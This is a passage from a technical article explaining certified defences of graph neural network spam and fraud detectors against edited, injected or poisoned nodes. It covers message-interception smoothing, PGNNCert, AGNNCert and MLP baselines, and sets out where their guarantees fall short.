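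Schuchardt and colleagues' method can also limit how many nodes the attacker controls, which is closer to a spammer's situation than a budget spread over the whole network. In their test with link deletions on Cora-ML, the certified ratio stopped falling beyond a certain total budget, because a fixed number of controlled nodes can reach only a limited number of targets.

Measuring an edit by the number of words changed does not suit an attacker well who owns an account and can rewrite all of its text. On Citeseer, deleting 351 words would empty only about 11 texts of average length.

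### Intercepting the message

*Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) measures an attack by the number of nodes edited rather than the number of words. The attacker may replace all the content of a controlled node after training, and the certificate does not depend on how much of it changes. The method makes the edited content unlikely to reach the node being classified.

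The detector makes thousands of copies of the graph. In each copy, it deletes each edge with one fixed probability and masks each node with a second fixed probability, replacing a masked node's features with a standard placeholder. A GNN classifies the target in each copy, and the detector outputs the most common label.

The guarantee follows from dividing the copies into two groups. Let $d$ be the probability that a message from the edited node reaches the target in a random copy. The share of votes for "spam" is then

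$$P(\text{spam})=P(\text{spam, no message})+P(\text{spam, message})$$

An edit leaves the first term unchanged because the deletions and masks do not depend on any node's content, and when no message arrives, the GNN has the same input for the target as before. The second term lies between 0 and $d$ both before and after the edit, so the whole share can change by at most $d$, even if the attacker controls the GNN's output in every copy where a message arrives.

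With two classes, the label is safe if the winning share minus $d$ is still above one half. Suppose the edited node has one direct link to the target, and the detector deletes edges with probability 0.6 and masks nodes with probability 0.5. The message arrives only if the edge survives and the node is unmasked, so

$$d=(1-0.6)(1-0.5)=0.2.$$

Suppose an edit can change each label's share of the votes by at most $d = 20$ percentage points. With two classes, a target with 85% of the votes for its label keeps at least 65% after any edit, so its label cannot change. A target with 65% could fall to 45%, so it gets no guarantee. With more than two classes, the leading label's share minus $d$ must exceed the runner-up's share plus $d$. For two classes, this is equivalent to requiring the leading label to keep more than half the votes.

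The example agrees with the general theorem that Scholten and colleagues prove for any edited node other than the target:

$$d\le\Big[1-\prod_q\big(1-(1-p_{\text{del}})^{|q|}\big)\Big](1-p_{\text{mask}})$$

The product covers every route $q$ from the edited node to the target that visits no node twice and whose length $|q|$, counted in edges, is at most the number of layers. For a single direct link, the formula reduces to $(1-p_{\text{del}})(1-p_{\text{mask}})$, which is 0.2 here. The bound is exact for GNNs with one or two layers and can be too high for deeper ones, where routes may share edges.

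### Distance and degree

The table applies the theorem to a two-layer GNN with the same settings.

| Position of the edited node | $d$ | Vote share needed for a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| One direct link | 0.20 | above 0.70 |
| A direct link and one shared neighbour | 0.25 | above 0.75 |
| Two hops away, one route | 0.08 | above 0.58 |
| Two hops away, three routes | 0.20 | above 0.70 |
| Two hops away, 20 routes | 0.48 | above 0.98 |
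| The target itself | 0.50 | none is enough |

A target with 65% of the votes is safe from an edit to a node two hops away if only one route connects them, but not from an edit to a direct neighbour. With three routes, an edit two hops away is as dangerous as an edit to a direct neighbour, and with 20 routes it is almost as dangerous as an edit to the target's own text.

Having many neighbours does not strengthen a target's guarantee here, although it protected targets in many attack experiments. The certificate assumes that any message that arrives can decide the vote, so it ignores how other neighbours dilute that message. One direct link therefore gives $d=0.2$ whether the target has two neighbours or 200. A high degree can weaken the guarantee by adding routes from other nodes and giving the attacker more nodes to choose from.

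Removing links strengthens the guarantee. When Scholten and colleagues reduced the number of directed links in Cora-ML from 15,962 to 14,606, the certified ratio against edits two hops away rose significantly, while clean accuracy stayed at about 80%. The guarantee assumes that the attacker acts after the detector removes the links and cannot influence which ones it removes.

### How many edited nodes the proof can cover

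If the attacker controls several nodes, a message may arrive from any of them. The theorem then bounds the probability by

$$d\le1-\prod_i(1-d_i)$$

where the $d_i$ belong to the most dangerous nodes within reach. Under the settings above, two direct neighbours give 0.36 and three give 0.49. Four give 0.59, and since a guarantee requires $d$ to be below one half, even a unanimous vote is not enough.

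More masking raises this limit but leaves the GNN with less information. In one of their main tests on Cora-ML, Scholten and colleagues deleted 31% of edges and masked 79.4% of nodes, and the GNN, a GAT, still had a clean accuracy of about 79%. At those settings, the formula allows guarantees against edits to at most four direct neighbours, or at most six nodes two hops away that each have one separate route. They plot certified accuracy as curves instead of listing figures, and report stronger guarantees when the edited nodes are further away. On a much larger network of 169,343 papers, clean accuracy was only 53% with similar settings.

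Part of the accuracy on Cora-ML came from an extra connection that always passes on the target's own unmasked text. This connection removes any protection against edits to the target, but the guarantee against edits to other nodes remains. A platform might accept this if it can check the target's content another way.

The detector estimates the vote shares from a sample of copies, so each guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, 99% in the main tests. If the leading labels' vote shares are too close, the detector gives no answer. A few thousand copies are enough. Certifying Cora-ML took 17 seconds, compared with up to 25 minutes for an earlier method that covers a limited number of changed features and links but not completely rewritten nodes.

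### Poisoned training data

Both methods assume that the attacker acts after training. If the detector trains on altered data, the hop limit no longer contains an edit. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, deal with this by training many separate classifiers. Their method, PGNNCert, has a version that works as follows:

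1. A fixed rule based on each node's number assigns all of the node's outgoing links to one of $S$ subgraphs. Every subgraph contains all the nodes but only a fraction of the links.
2. A separate GNN trains on each subgraph.
3. To label a node, all $S$ GNNs vote.

If a new node's outgoing links are all in one subgraph, its content can reach other nodes only there, so it can alter only one of the GNNs. An added or deleted link can alter two GNNs, because its two directions may be in different subgraphs. The label is safe if the number of altered GNNs is at most half the winning margin. For example, if 51 GNNs vote 36 to 15 for "spam" and an attacker flips ten of the 36 votes, the result is 26 to 25 and the label stays the same. This guarantee is certain because neither the assignment of links nor the vote is random.

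PGNNCert requires $S$ times as much training and gives each GNN less information. With 50 subgraphs, its guarantee covered up to 25 changes on the node-classification networks. Clean accuracy with GCNs fell from 73% to 68% on Cora-ML and from 86% to 85% on PubMed. With 60 subgraphs on Cora-ML, certified accuracy at 25 changes was 58.8%. Accuracy was still 66.1% against an actual attack that altered 40 links and nodes, well beyond the guarantee.

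In *AGNNCert*, Li and Wang (2025) use the same division of links to defend against changes made after training. If the target itself is not edited, rewriting one node changes at most one vote, however many links that node has. They report certified accuracy of about 70% when the attacker can alter 200 nodes and links in total.

Li and colleagues say that PGNNCert also covers edited features in the training data. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that this part of the guarantee fails for node classification, because every node is present in every subgraph. They are clearly right about labelled nodes. Each GNN trains on such a node's own features, so one rewritten post could alter every GNN. An unlabelled node should have no effect on training in a subgraph where it has no outgoing links, so the guarantee may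 still hold for unlabelled nodes. The failure for labelled nodes matters to a platform that trains on accounts its moderators have reviewed, since a spammer may own some of those accounts.

### The classifier that ignores links

A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple neural network, classifies each node from its own features alone, so an edit to one node cannot change the labels it gives to others. Its labels also stay the same however many links an attacker changes, so its certified accuracy against changed links always equals its clean accuracy. Gosch and colleagues call a certificate trivial if its certified accuracy is lower than the MLP's, because a defender would do better to drop the links.

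The comparison is demanding on these networks because MLPs do well on them. The table shows clean accuracy.

| Network | MLP, no links | GCN |
|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 74.0% | 78.8% |
| Citeseer | 70.4% | 67.5% |
| Cora | 67.8% | 76.2% |
| PubMed | 73.1% | 83.7% |

On Cora-ML, the GCN was less than 5 percentage points more accurate than the MLP without an attack, so a certificate for the GCN is useful only if it guarantees that an attack lowers accuracy by less than that gap. On Citeseer, the MLP was more accurate even without an attack.

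Gosch and colleagues reran PGNNCert on its designers' own data splits, with 60 subgraphs, and found that it did worse than the MLP on every network. This is probably because dividing the links among the subgraphs leaves very few in each. Cora-ML has 7,981 links, or about 133 per subgraph, so at most about 266 of its 2,810 nodes have a neighbour in each one. A GCN with no links is an MLP, so the ensemble was largely a vote among MLPs.

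The same question applies to the 70% certified accuracy that Li and Wang report. To withstand 200 altered votes, a detector needs a winning margin of at least 400 votes, and so at least 400 subgraphs. On a network the size of Cora-ML, each subgraph would have about 20 links. Comparing the detector with an MLP, which ignores links, would show whether those links still improve accuracy.

Gosch and colleagues add artificial links to restore the missing evidence. Within each subgraph, a GNN first predicts the nodes' classes, the method links pairs that the GNN confidently places in the same class, and a second GNN trains on the result. This raised certified accuracy above the MLP's for part of the range of budgets, even with 800 subgraphs. On Cora-ML, though, clean accuracy was about 76%, so the certificate's advantage over an MLP was at most about 2 points. The method also depends on homophily.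 In tests on artificial networks, it began to help when about 60% of links connected nodes of the same class.

This certificate covers changed links and changed training labels but not changed content. It assigns links to subgraphs by the features of the nodes at both ends and assumes those features are genuine. Rewriting a post could move all of its links to other subgraphs.

The MLP is just as hard to beat when an attacker edits a neighbour after training, because it never uses the neighbour's content. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023) makes the same point about new nodes. Scholten and colleagues warn that an MLP that sees the test nodes during training can memorise the labels that a GNN gives them, and then appear both accurate and unaffected by neighbours. They therefore kept the test nodes out of training in their main experiments.

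Ignoring links is a worse option for a spam filter, which often has little text to judge. An MLP, which ignores links, also has no special protection when spammers rewrite their own posts, and they can do that more easily than they can edit anyone else's. A useful certificate for a spam filter would have to limit the effect of an edited neighbour while keeping the benefit of links.

### What the proofs leave out

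The collective certificate's most serious omission is that it doesn't cover added links. An attacker who can add links can bring any two nodes within two hops of each other, so no part of the network is far from any other. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore exclude added links, which they consider less relevant in practice. That may be reasonable for citations in published papers, but spammers on a social network can add links in seconds by following strangers.

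Message interception has a similar limit because its formula needs to know the routes, and Scholten and colleagues note that an attacker could add any number of them. A platform could partly avoid this by running the certificate on its current network, where the links of any fake accounts are already visible. The proof would then show that a label would be the same without any one of those accounts. This works only through edge deletion, because a masked new account can still affect its neighbours. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* and *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* solve the problem by deleting whole nodes at random, and cover new nodes with a limited number of links. AGNNCert covers both new nodes and new links.

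Large groups of attackers are harder to guarantee against. With masking alone, a guarantee against ten rewritten nodes requires the detector to mask more than 93% of all nodes in each copy. The fraud gangs that MonTi hid on YelpChi added 25 reviews on average. Voting over subgraphs can in principle give a guarantee against that many, but only if the winning label leads by at least 50 votes.

The published tests of the certificates above do not cover spam or fraud. The main experiments used citation networks and Amazon products. Li and Wang give fake accounts as a motivation, but their two real-world datasets contain products bought together and vulnerable computer code. The more recent *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) uses data on power grids and proteins.

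Results on citation networks may not carry over to social networks, which often have many more links per node. More links hurt message interception because they give an edit more routes to spread, but they may help voting over subgraphs because each subgraph keeps more of a node's links. An account in the Twitter data that Finkelshtein and colleagues used has about 46 links. Splitting these among 60 subgraphs would leave about 0.8 links in each, compared with about 0.1 for a paper in Cora-ML.
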